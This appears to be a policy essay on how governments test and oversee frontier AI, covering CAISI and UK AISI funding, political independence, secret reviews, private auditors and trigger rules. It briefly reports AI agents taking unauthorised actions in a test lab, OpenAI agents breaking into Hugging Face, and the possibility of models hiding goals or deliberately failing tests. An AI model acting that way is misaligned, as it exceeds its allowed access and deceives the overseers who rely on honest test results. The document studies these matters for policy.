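The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the US centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Official figures support this. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to the leaders of the House spending committee, gives the same $10 million, out of $55 million for AI work at NIST, the centre's parent body. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's funding at $11 million. DSIT (2025), the UK science department, planned to give UK AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27, which is about $80 million, or seven to eight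 times the American figure.

Other published comparisons of American and British funding use different totals. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the gap at "almost six times", because it adds half of a two-year $10 million loan to the American total. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) compares $10 million for one year with £360 million for the British institute. The larger figure appears to cover several years, so comparing the two directly would overstate the gap about sixfold.

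UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, CAISI wants to hire 34 more people, with the best-paid scientists among them earning $169,279 a year. OpenAI's heaviest AI users each use that much worth of AI, at list prices, in about seven days. Even if Congress grants the full request, CAISI's budget would be about $27 million, roughly a third of UK AISI's.

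CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST now also runs CAISI.

The quality of CAISSI's work is harder to judge. The documents that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with its Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none from CAISSI. This suggests that CAISSI found less, but it may have reported its findings privately, and companies choose what to list. CAISSI also employs some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making models do what people intend.

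UK AISI shows that a government can test AI models well. Six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the institute released findings that security experts widely cited. But its budget will fall from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year and stay there until 2029/30, so inflation will reduce its real value while models become harder to test. Governments can fix incompetence by paying for skilled staff and keeping the director in place. A government that will do neither should commission its tests from someone else.

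### Independence from politicians

In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says the halt was to last while officials implemented a new executive order. CAISSI had not resumed publishing by November. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI.

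Critics fear that officials will change or tone down the findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. They have a point about influence, since the centre did not have much while it was at a distance from the White House. The administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable apparently only days after CAISSI tested the model, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and the tests had little effect on it.

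Britain's institute also has close ties to political leaders, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. This is less worrying because her second job is publicly known and the institute still publishes its reports. The danger is that a politician could secretly stop or change a report. A law requiring testers to publish within, say, 30 days of briefing a minister would remove that power while still allowing private briefings.

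If officials suppress some alarms, a clean result may no longer justify permitting a system, as the invented test from earlier shows. That test catches 80 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 20 per cent of safe ones. Suppose the minister starts with a 20 per cent chance of danger and restricts a system when the chance is above 10 per cent. If the testers report honestly, a clean result lowers the chance to 5.9 per cent and she permits the system. But suppose officials quietly turn half of all flags into clean results. Out of 1,000 systems, 120 dangerous ones and 720 safe ones would then be cleared. A cleared system would have a 14.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, so she should restrict it despite the clean report. A flag would still be equally strong evidence of danger, because the officials bury true and false alarms at the same rate. When a government is under pressure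 to reassure people, its alarms are therefore better evidence than its reassurances. The reverse may be true if security officials gain power from alarm.

CAISI's official purpose is another difficulty. NIST asked for the extra money partly to advance "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and the centre's duties include testing Chinese models. Those tests may be sound, but a minister in Brazil would want someone else to repeat them. The same request set a target of eight published reports on frontier models in 2027, or four without the new money. Such a target is useful because outsiders can count the reports and ask about any that are missing.

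Individuals can have divided loyalties as well. Matt Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds research. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government whether any conflict of interest would be too serious to manage by having him step out of particular decisions. ARIA doesn't decide whether Anthropic's models are safe, but an institute that tests them would have to treat some conflicts as too serious to manage that way.

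### Testing by permission

UK AISI can test unreleased models only if their developers, mostly American companies, agree. This arrangement worked well in April 2026, when the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' claim that Anthropic was the first developer to keep a major model from the institute before launch.

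Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request. The stated reason, to secure American systems first, is understandable, since a model that finds flaws in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it first. But the request also means that the US government decides when Britain gets its evidence.

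The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The Indian Express reported in October that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others. The access remains voluntary. When asked about it, Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

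The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex thinks an institute that waits for companies to volunteer "has no teeth", and wants governments to make testing compulsory. A law would help with any model that a company wants to sell in Britain, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the United States could use. The EU had the same problem. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and how American export controls blocked it days later. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, when Mythos 5.1 was already out.

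*US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that, according to Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted earlier access to relevant US government information before the US imposed similar restrictions again. Earlier warning would be welcome, but it wouldn't enable them to test the model.

An institute that depends on developers for access to their next models also has a reason to soften its criticism of current ones. There is little sign of this in Britain so far. In August, UK AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory, and The Next Web counts the institute among the most direct critics of how such agents behave.

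### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, led to CAISSI's silence. It told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, to design a system of reviews. Developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Taking part is voluntary because a president can't create new legal duties without a law that authorizes them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that the White House intends to keep the review framework secret.

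Some secrecy is sensible. A full account of how a model broke into a simulated power network would help the next attacker, and a list of the biological questions it answered correctly could help someone choose which model to ask. Companies won't show unreleased work to an institute that might leak it to competitors. If testers publish their questions, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and high scores would then prove little.

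But none of these reasons requires the government to hide the rules of the review. De Mooy accepts that reviews before release are reasonable and that some technical findings should stay classified. She compares them with export controls on encryption, for which the US government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules but kept its own methods of assessment secret. For AI, she wants it to answer five questions in public:

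- which capabilities bring a model under review, and on what evidence;
- how long a review can last, and what happens when the time runs out;
- who may use a model while its release is limited, and why them;
- how a developer can challenge a decision;
- what the public will learn, and when.

In summer 2026, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group for two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access, but the government never published the criteria for choosing them. A hospital that relied on one of Anthropic's models could have lost access without warning and without knowing what would restore it.

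De Mooy would let a company release its model when the review period expired, unless the government named a legal power to stop it and gave its reasons. That is a good rule for a model on the developer's own servers, but it is too lenient for an open-weight model, because an understaffed reviewer could let through a model that nobody can recall. The minister should be able to extend the review of an open-weight model, provided she announces and explains the extension.

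Secret reviews can also falsely reassure the public. A company could tell customers that its model had completed a 30-day government review, but the customers could not know whether anyone had tested for the danger they cared about. The choice of reviewer adds to the problem, because an agency that breaks into foreign computers may sometimes prefer to keep a newly found weakness secret.

UK AISI does better. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* credits it with publishing methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source testing platform, so other scientists can repeat some of its work. But it has been less open with Parliament. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its request for a meeting had still not been confirmed after almost two months. Such meetings matter because an institute can't publish everything. A few legislators with security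 clearance could read the full reports and tell the public whether the published summaries were fair.

### Monitoring models without monitoring people

Testing a model before release reveals nothing about the public, because the public isn't using it yet. But a government that monitors a released model to learn how criminals use it could end up reading everybody else's conversations, including what they say about their illnesses, debts and marriages.

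Searching for rare plotters would also flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000 would flag 90 plotters and about 100,000 other people. The police would have to investigate about 1,100 innocent people for each plotter flagged. Many users would guess that they could be flagged, and would stop asking about explosives for their chemistry homework or about how to report a dishonest employer.

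Companies already scan conversations for misuse, and people may reasonably dislike that too. But a company can only close an account or report the user, while a state can arrest them. A government can learn how common a type of misuse is without collecting names or transcripts. It can require the company to count cases using an agreed method, and it can pay independent statisticians to check a sample on the company's premises.

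Never collecting conversations protects people better than legal limits on the use of stored data, because a future government can lift those limits. American law forbids the Census Bureau to share people's answers with the police. But Congress suspended similar protections during the Second World War, when the bureau supplied data that helped the authorities round up Japanese Americans.

### Whether private evaluators do better

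Private evaluators have the same problem with access as UK AISI, and it is often worse. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators follow, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Another evaluator told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks this is because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

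A second dependence is financial. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. It has disclosed that this and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". The private evaluators do compare well with CAISI on openness, though. SecureBio reported that it had four days for testing, but CAISI has not made public how long it had for its latest tests.

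In September 2026 Anthropic tried to solve the access problem by inviting in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, who will have much the same access as employees and could see things a visiting tester would miss. But another part of Accenture has a deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and a harsh report could damage that deal. According to NPR, neither company addressed this potential conflict of interest in its press release.

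The White House accord of 29 September makes outside checks more common but no more independent. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* describes the auditors' job as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A model could work as intended and still help someone attack a power station. The accord is voluntary, and the administration hasn't said how it will check that companies keep their promises.

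Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a more developed proposal in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. Properly funded government bodies would test for national security risks such as cyberattacks, and a network of private organisations would inspect developers to see whether their claims about safety and security were true. Ball opposes licences for AI models because he thinks the risks are too varied for any single agency to understand, and because both the industry and its opponents would pressure whoever issued them.

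Ball is right that several specialised bodies could know more than one agency, and a president would find it harder to silence ten organisations than one. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, a verifier with a reputation for finding problems will lose customers. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would partly address this by having CAISSI license and oversee the verifiers. Developers would have to hire one, though they could ignore its recommendations.

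An experiment in India suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor matters a great deal. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to a random group of factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Their reports became much more accurate, and the factories then polluted less. Smoke is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so repeat inspections would catch fewer bad audits of AI. The arrangement would still remove an AI evaluator's main reason to please the developer.

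Even with private verification, somebody has to collect the money, assign the auditors and check their work, and the obvious candidate is a public body. The question of whether to trust the government therefore remains, but the government's job is smaller, and a modest agency might do it well. However, a White House that can remove CAISSI's director in four days could also pressure the office that licenses the verifiers.

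### An accident investigator for AI

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so it could examine the department's failures as freely as an airline's. The president appoints its five members for fixed terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from one party. The board can demand evidence but can't fine anyone or write regulations. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and the department must respond within 90 days to any recommendations addressed to it.

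The board lets the manufacturer and the airline take part because their engineers know the aircraft best. It keeps their lawyers out and writes the conclusions itself. Courts cannot admit the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to hold back.

Most of this would suit the Medicare breach. An Australian board could have demanded OpenAI's records, questioned its engineers, and explained publicly why the company took so long to notice what its agent had done. It could also have asked why the government's portal was so easy to enter, a question that an investigator answering to the responsible minister might prefer to avoid. Airliners must carry flight recorders, and a similar rule could require developers to keep their agents' logs for a fixed period.

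The board's full investigations would be too slow for AI, since they often take more than a year for a major accident, and a developer would have replaced its model by then. Its preliminary reports are a better example to follow because they usually appear within about 30 days and stick to the known facts. The board also learns of accidents quickly because a missing airliner is hard to overlook, whereas an AI agent's intrusion may go unnoticed for weeks.

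To decide whether to allow next month's AI release, a minister needs an agency more like the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration than an accident investigator. That agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. It buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't refuse to supply one. A government can test released AI models in the same way, but it needs the developer's consent or a legal power to test unreleased ones.

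A good statute does not guarantee independence. In May 2025 President Trump removed the vice chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. Fixed terms and party-balance rules are still worth having where they can't prevent interference, because they make it more visible and more awkward.

### Which objections good design can answer

| Objection | Can good design answer it? |
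|---|---|
| The testers lack money, staff or a permanent head | Yes, with a budget set for several years and a director on a fixed term |
| Politicians can bury a report | Mostly, with a legal duty to publish by a set date |
| Nobody knows the rules of a review | Yes, by publishing the triggers, time limits and outcomes |
| The government wants its own country's companies to succeed | In part, if other institutes can repeat the tests |
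| Some findings are too dangerous to publish | In part, if legislators or other cleared outsiders can read them |
| Another country controls access to the models | Only for models that companies want to sell in the country doing the testing |
| Records of what people ask a chatbot could be used against them | Only if the government never holds the records |

Only the last objection in the table rules out a whole kind of data collection. A government shouldn't gather identifiable conversations to learn about AI in general, however well it runs its institute. If the police suspect a particular person, they can ask a judge for a warrant.

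Design can only partly answer some objections to government evidence. These objections apply to every government, but they are reasons to have more than one source of evidence. Private evaluators share several of the same weaknesses, and they can't compel a developer to disclose anything. A minister whose own institute is weak could begin by paying outside evaluators from public funds and publishing their findings, but would still need the law to make developers give them access.

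## Acting before the evidence is complete

Evidence from a good testing institute can improve a minister's decisions, but she will still have to make them, sometimes before the results arrive. If a company wants to release a model on Friday and the laboratory trial ends next spring, letting the release go ahead in the meantime is as much a decision as blocking it.

A policymaker can act without knowing which of her advisers is right. She can choose policies that work tolerably in many futures, make society better at withstanding harm, or restrict the most dangerous steps early. She can also protect her ability to impose restrictions later, or decide now what will happen if a particular warning sign appears. These approaches suit different dangers, and she can combine them.

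### Policies that work in many futures

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations didn't allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Such a cut-off is little use if advisers disagree about which side of it an AI-assisted attack falls on.

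Robust Decision Making, a method that Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts with the policies instead of a forecast:

1. List the policies worth considering and what they should achieve.
2. Generate many plausible futures by varying the assumptions that people disagree about.
3. Work out how each policy does in each future, and find the conditions in which it fails.
4. Revise the policies to cope with those conditions, then test them again.

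Analysts normally generate the futures by computer. A minister can try a rough version by hand with the five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so officials can add a policy and ask what it would change. The ratings below are illustrative judgements and don't come from the office.

| Scenario for 2030 | Leave safety to developers | License every advanced model | Require tests and strengthen defences |
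|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn: progress slows, and defences mostly keep pace with attacks | Good | Poor: delays useful products for little extra safety | Fair: wastes some money |
| Open Frontier: progress slows, but open-weight models nearly match the best, and attackers outpace defenders | Poor: misuse spreads widely | Poor: attackers download foreign models | Good: defences work whoever made the model |
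| Augmented Growth: AI can do most remote work, and allies share safety standards | Fair: relies on other countries' standards | Fair: safe but slow | Good |
| Transformation Economy: two US companies dominate, and many office workers lose their jobs | Poor: serious misuse persists | Poor: may entrench the two companies | Fair: reduces misuse but does nothing about jobs |
| Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and some systems hide their goals | Poor | Fair at best: covers only models offered in Britain | Poor: tests may miss hidden goals |

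Requiring tests and strengthening defences is the most robust of the three policies, but it fails in the Take-Off scenario. The minister could add an automatic restriction on any model that crosses an agreed danger level. She would also need a separate policy for unemployment. Even the revised policy might fail in Take-Off, because the US controls the leading systems in that scenario.

The main weakness of this method is that the result depends on which futures people include. Progress slows in two of the five scenarios, so a minister who counted the good ratings would unintentionally give slow progress a weight of 40 per cent. The range of scenarios has also shifted. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) included one called "AI Disappoints", in which capabilities improved only somewhat, whereas in the slowest of the 2026 scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030.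 Officials who use only the new set won't find out which policies would waste money if AI stalled now.

Mengesha and colleagues apply the same thinking to what a government must be able to do in a crisis. In a pilot, they rated 13 government capabilities, such as cutting off a rogue system's computing power, against a range of imagined AI crises. Coordination among the responsible bodies and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules they tried for setting priorities. Some crises in which people lost control of AI needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail. The researchers did the ratings themselves and treat the rankings as tentative. Still, deciding in advance which department would lead in each type of crisis requires almost no resources.

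### Low-regret measures

Some measures are worth taking even if the danger turns out to be small. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed five criteria for choosing them. It was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research. Under the criteria, a measure should:

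- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that people are likely to misuse.

The institute lists 23 measures that it believes are low-regret. A good example is raising the budget of the US testing centre to at least $84 million a year, because a stronger centre would also be useful for dangers that don't involve automated research. Tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, also on the list, are less clearly low-regret. They would cost the manufacturers sales and slow the spread of AI in some countries, so the judgement depends partly on whose interests are counted.

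Low-regret measures are mostly preparation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its downsides. A government could adopt all 23 recommendations and still not know whether to allow an imminent model release.

### Resilience

Resilience would help with dangers that nobody predicted, because it doesn't depend on where the harm comes from. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience should be central to AI policy. They give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write a fraudulent email. The model lacks the context to distinguish a persuasive email meant for fraud from one meant for marketing, so its safeguards will either obstruct honest users or let the criminal through. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work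 whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he was much more worried about its dangers. AI models develop abilities that even their makers didn't expect, he argued, which could justify stopping companies from selling them. In a 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limiting who has powerful AI makes society brittle:

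1. Such limits work only while other people can't build or obtain an equally capable model.
2. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals catch up within months.
3. Governments must therefore keep tightening the limits or watch them fail.
4. If a country has relied on the limits and neglected its defences, it will suffer more when they fail.

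The history of computer security gives Kapoor and Narayanan some support. For years, anyone has been able to freely obtain automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders have used them to fix their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. Fifteen-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the damage.

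The second step is too strong. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, so the supply of chips is a bottleneck for anyone building such a model, though not for someone running a downloaded copy. The argument also doesn't show that temporary limits are useless. If a limit gives hospitals and power companies four months to repair their systems before criminals get the same tools, it makes society more resilient. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that well-designed testing before release could give defenders this sort of head start.

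A harder objection is that society can't absorb some harms. The Institute for Progress warns that some fields may be "offense-dominant", meaning that people can't develop or deploy defences in time. Suppose an engineered disease starts with one case, cases double every five days, and a vaccine takes 100 days. There could be about a million cases before the vaccine is ready. The most important defences are those already in place, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. If those checks fail, even a good recovery plan will come too late for many people.

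Resilience may also fall short against AI systems that escape control. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that an organisation would trust a system with important decisions only after it had behaved well in less important work. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could decide whether to trust them.

Resilience is still the best thing to spend money on first, because it protects against existing criminals as well as future AI. But it is hard to carry out, because thousands of schools, hospitals and small agencies have to act, and most have no security experts of their own. A restriction on AI companies affects far fewer organisations, which is one reason governments find it tempting.

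### Precaution

In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed that when damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. This is the best-known version of the precautionary principle, and it doesn't require governments to ban everything that might be dangerous.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) explains why acting early on poor evidence can be better than acting later on good evidence. Closing a border may stop an epidemic when only a few people are infected. Once the disease has spread, doctors know far more about it, but closing the border achieves much less. Similarly, restricting an open-weight model achieves much less once people have copies, even if policymakers understand its risks better by then.

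Early restriction is easiest to justify when:

- nobody could undo the harm;
- the chance to prevent it will probably pass before better evidence arrives;
- the government can lift the restriction later without much lasting damage;
- no milder measure would work as well.

If a developer can't rule out that its model would help novices make a pathogen, a six-month delay in publishing the model's weights could meet all four conditions, especially if people could use the model on the developer's servers in the meantime. A permanent ban on open-weight models would need much stronger evidence. In the earlier invented example, permanent restriction caused a loss of 10 units and releasing a dangerous system caused a loss of 100. If delaying release long enough to run the original test caused a loss of 2, testing first would be the best choice when the chance of danger was between about 5 and 23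 per cent.

The usual objection to precautionary restrictions is that they also carry risks. A model that can find software flaws is useful to the people who fix them, and limiting access could leave those people worse equipped than attackers who ignore the law. Restrictions can also concentrate power in the few companies allowed to continue. A rule against any step that might cause irreversible harm would therefore count against both releasing a model and withholding it, and policymakers would still have to compare the two dangers.

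Kapoor and Narayanan add that a government needs stronger reasons when it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm. Their example is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The narrower law didn't restrict chemists and journalists, and a precautionary rule on AI should be similarly narrow.

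### Keeping options open

A minister might decide against restricting AI now but want to be able to do so in 2029. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose this ability while they wait. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has co-written proposals for halting dangerous AI development. His argument runs as follows:

1. Governments may one day want to stop companies from training more advanced models.
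2. To do so reliably, they must be able to find and monitor the chips used for training.
3. Current trends are making this harder, and many of the changes are difficult or impossible to reverse.
4. Nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late.
5. Preparing now would cost relatively little.
6. Governments should therefore prepare now.

The first premise is a modest claim. Even someone who thinks a halt is unlikely to be necessary might make a small sacrifice to keep it possible, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

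The second argument is convincing if the goal is a strict halt. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. It is therefore much easier to stop people from training a dangerous model than from using one that already exists. But he accepts that chip monitoring matters less to governments that would settle for reporting rules or legal liability, which offer less certainty.

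Barnett identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose control, from chip smuggling to war between the US and China. He judges five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. The evidence is strongest for improvements in training methods. Estimates of how much they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would need 100 in a little over six years at the slowest rate, or in about 20 months at the fastest. The time left to act does seem to be running out, but nobody knows how quickly.

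His fourth premise supports acting early, but it doesn't show that the deadline is close. Someone could have made the same argument in 2020 and could make it in 2035. If nobody can tell when the point of no return will come, the case for acting now depends heavily on how cheap the preparations are.

Some measures that would keep open the option of halting AI development impose little burden, such as asking companies to report their stocks of chips and funding research on how to monitor them. Barnett also suggests more disruptive measures: new chips should work only if their location can be verified, and governments should discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. A university that wanted its own machines would lose some independence, and a few cloud companies would gain power. This could make it harder to keep AI development spread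 among many organisations.

Barnett's current proposals also would not slow improvements in training methods, which he considers one of the hardest changes to reverse. They would help governments track chips, but only until training methods became so efficient that chips hardly mattered. His argument therefore supports a limited programme of preparation but doesn't establish that the programme would preserve the option for long.

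The Institute for Progress is less sure than Barnett that governments will need to slow AI down, but both recommend research on verification and better tracking of chip sales. A minister could start with those measures.

### What makes a trigger work

A trigger, or if-then rule, lets people who disagree about the future agree on what to do if a particular thing happens. An adviser who expects no dangerous models before 2040 loses little by accepting a rule that he thinks won't apply until then. A good trigger meets four conditions:

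- People can observe whether the event has happened.
- Someone other than the developer measures it.
- It gives enough warning for the response to work.
- Somebody already has the authority and money to carry out the response.

The third condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose an AI agent becomes a serious danger to power networks when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 12 hours, and the network companies need a year to prepare. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February, it will grow nearly sixfold in that year. The trigger has to go off when agents can complete tasks that take an expert about two hours. If the preparations take three years, it would have to go off at tasks of less than four minutes. Models passed that level long ago, so in that case the companies should start now.

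OpenAI acted on a trigger it had set in advance when it developed GPT-6 Astra. Its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, include a "Critical" level for the most dangerous hacking skills. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

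The threshold was in place before the release, and OpenAI accepted a commercial cost. But the company itself decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold and how to respond. The break-in at Hugging Face had also happened weeks earlier, so a rule that mainly controls release would have applied too late to prevent it.

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the new policy makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals take verifiable measures.

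Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, because if one careful company stops while the others carry on, less careful ones may take the lead. But a government can't plan much around a pledge that a company can rewrite before keeping it becomes expensive. The two cases suggest that companies find it easier to limit one ability of a finished model than to stop building models while their rivals continue, though OpenAI could still rewrite its rules too. If a minister wants a company to bear a large cost for public safety, she should set out in law when the company must act and apply the same rule to its competitors.

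She should also do this before a disaster. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who wants governments to slow the AI race, expects the next shocking incident to produce furious voters and a rush to legislate, led by politicians who know little about AI, so he wants people to draft good laws now. In the US, it might take a shock to pass one, because a president who opposes binding rules can veto it. To override him, supporters need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, but the Democrats won at least 250 and 56 seats in November. Campaigners who have already written a law may also claim that any incident justifies it. A trigger guards against this if it specifies the exact event beforehand.

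Triggers are weakest against dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Barnett also warns that people may recognise a threshold only after passing it, and a model that detects it is being tested could deliberately fail. Triggers should therefore supplement resilience.

### A sample trigger

This trigger concerns attacks on the electricity supply, and its numbers are illustrative. It has two thresholds because a single success in 20 attempts is a good reason to warn defenders but a weak one for restricting a company. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of setting off the warning and about an 8 per cent chance of setting off the restriction. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has about a 96 per cent chance of setting off the restriction. The rule can't cover a foreign company's model if the company never offers it in the country.

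1. The rule covers every general-purpose AI model that a developer plans to offer in the country, and every major upgrade to a model already on offer.
2. At least 30 days before release, the developer gives the national testing institute full access to the model with its safeguards switched off. Without this access, the developer may not release the model.
3. The institute gives the model 20 attempts to cut off the power in a defended copy of an electricity company's network. The model starts outside the network, gets no human help and may use up to £10,000 of computing power per attempt. An unexpected route counts as a success if it would also work on a real network.
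4. If the model succeeds once, the institute tells the energy regulator and the electricity companies within 24 hours. The companies must repair the weaknesses it used within 60 days, and an emergency fund that parliament has already approved pays for the work.
5. If the model succeeds three times or more, the developer may not publish its weights. It may offer the model to the public only on its own servers, and only after the institute has confirmed that the safeguards block such attacks. Security teams approved by the regulator may use the full version to find and repair flaws.
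6. These restrictions start automatically, under a law that parliament has already passed. The minister may lift them early only if she publishes her reasons and parliament agrees.
7. The developer may ask for a second test by an outside evaluator, which the institute chooses and pays. The evaluator reports within 14 days, and the restrictions stay in force until then.
8. The institute repeats the test every 90 days on an up-to-date copy of the network. The restrictions end when the model succeeds fewer than three times in 20.
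9. The institute publishes each result within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The rule expires after two years unless parliament renews it.
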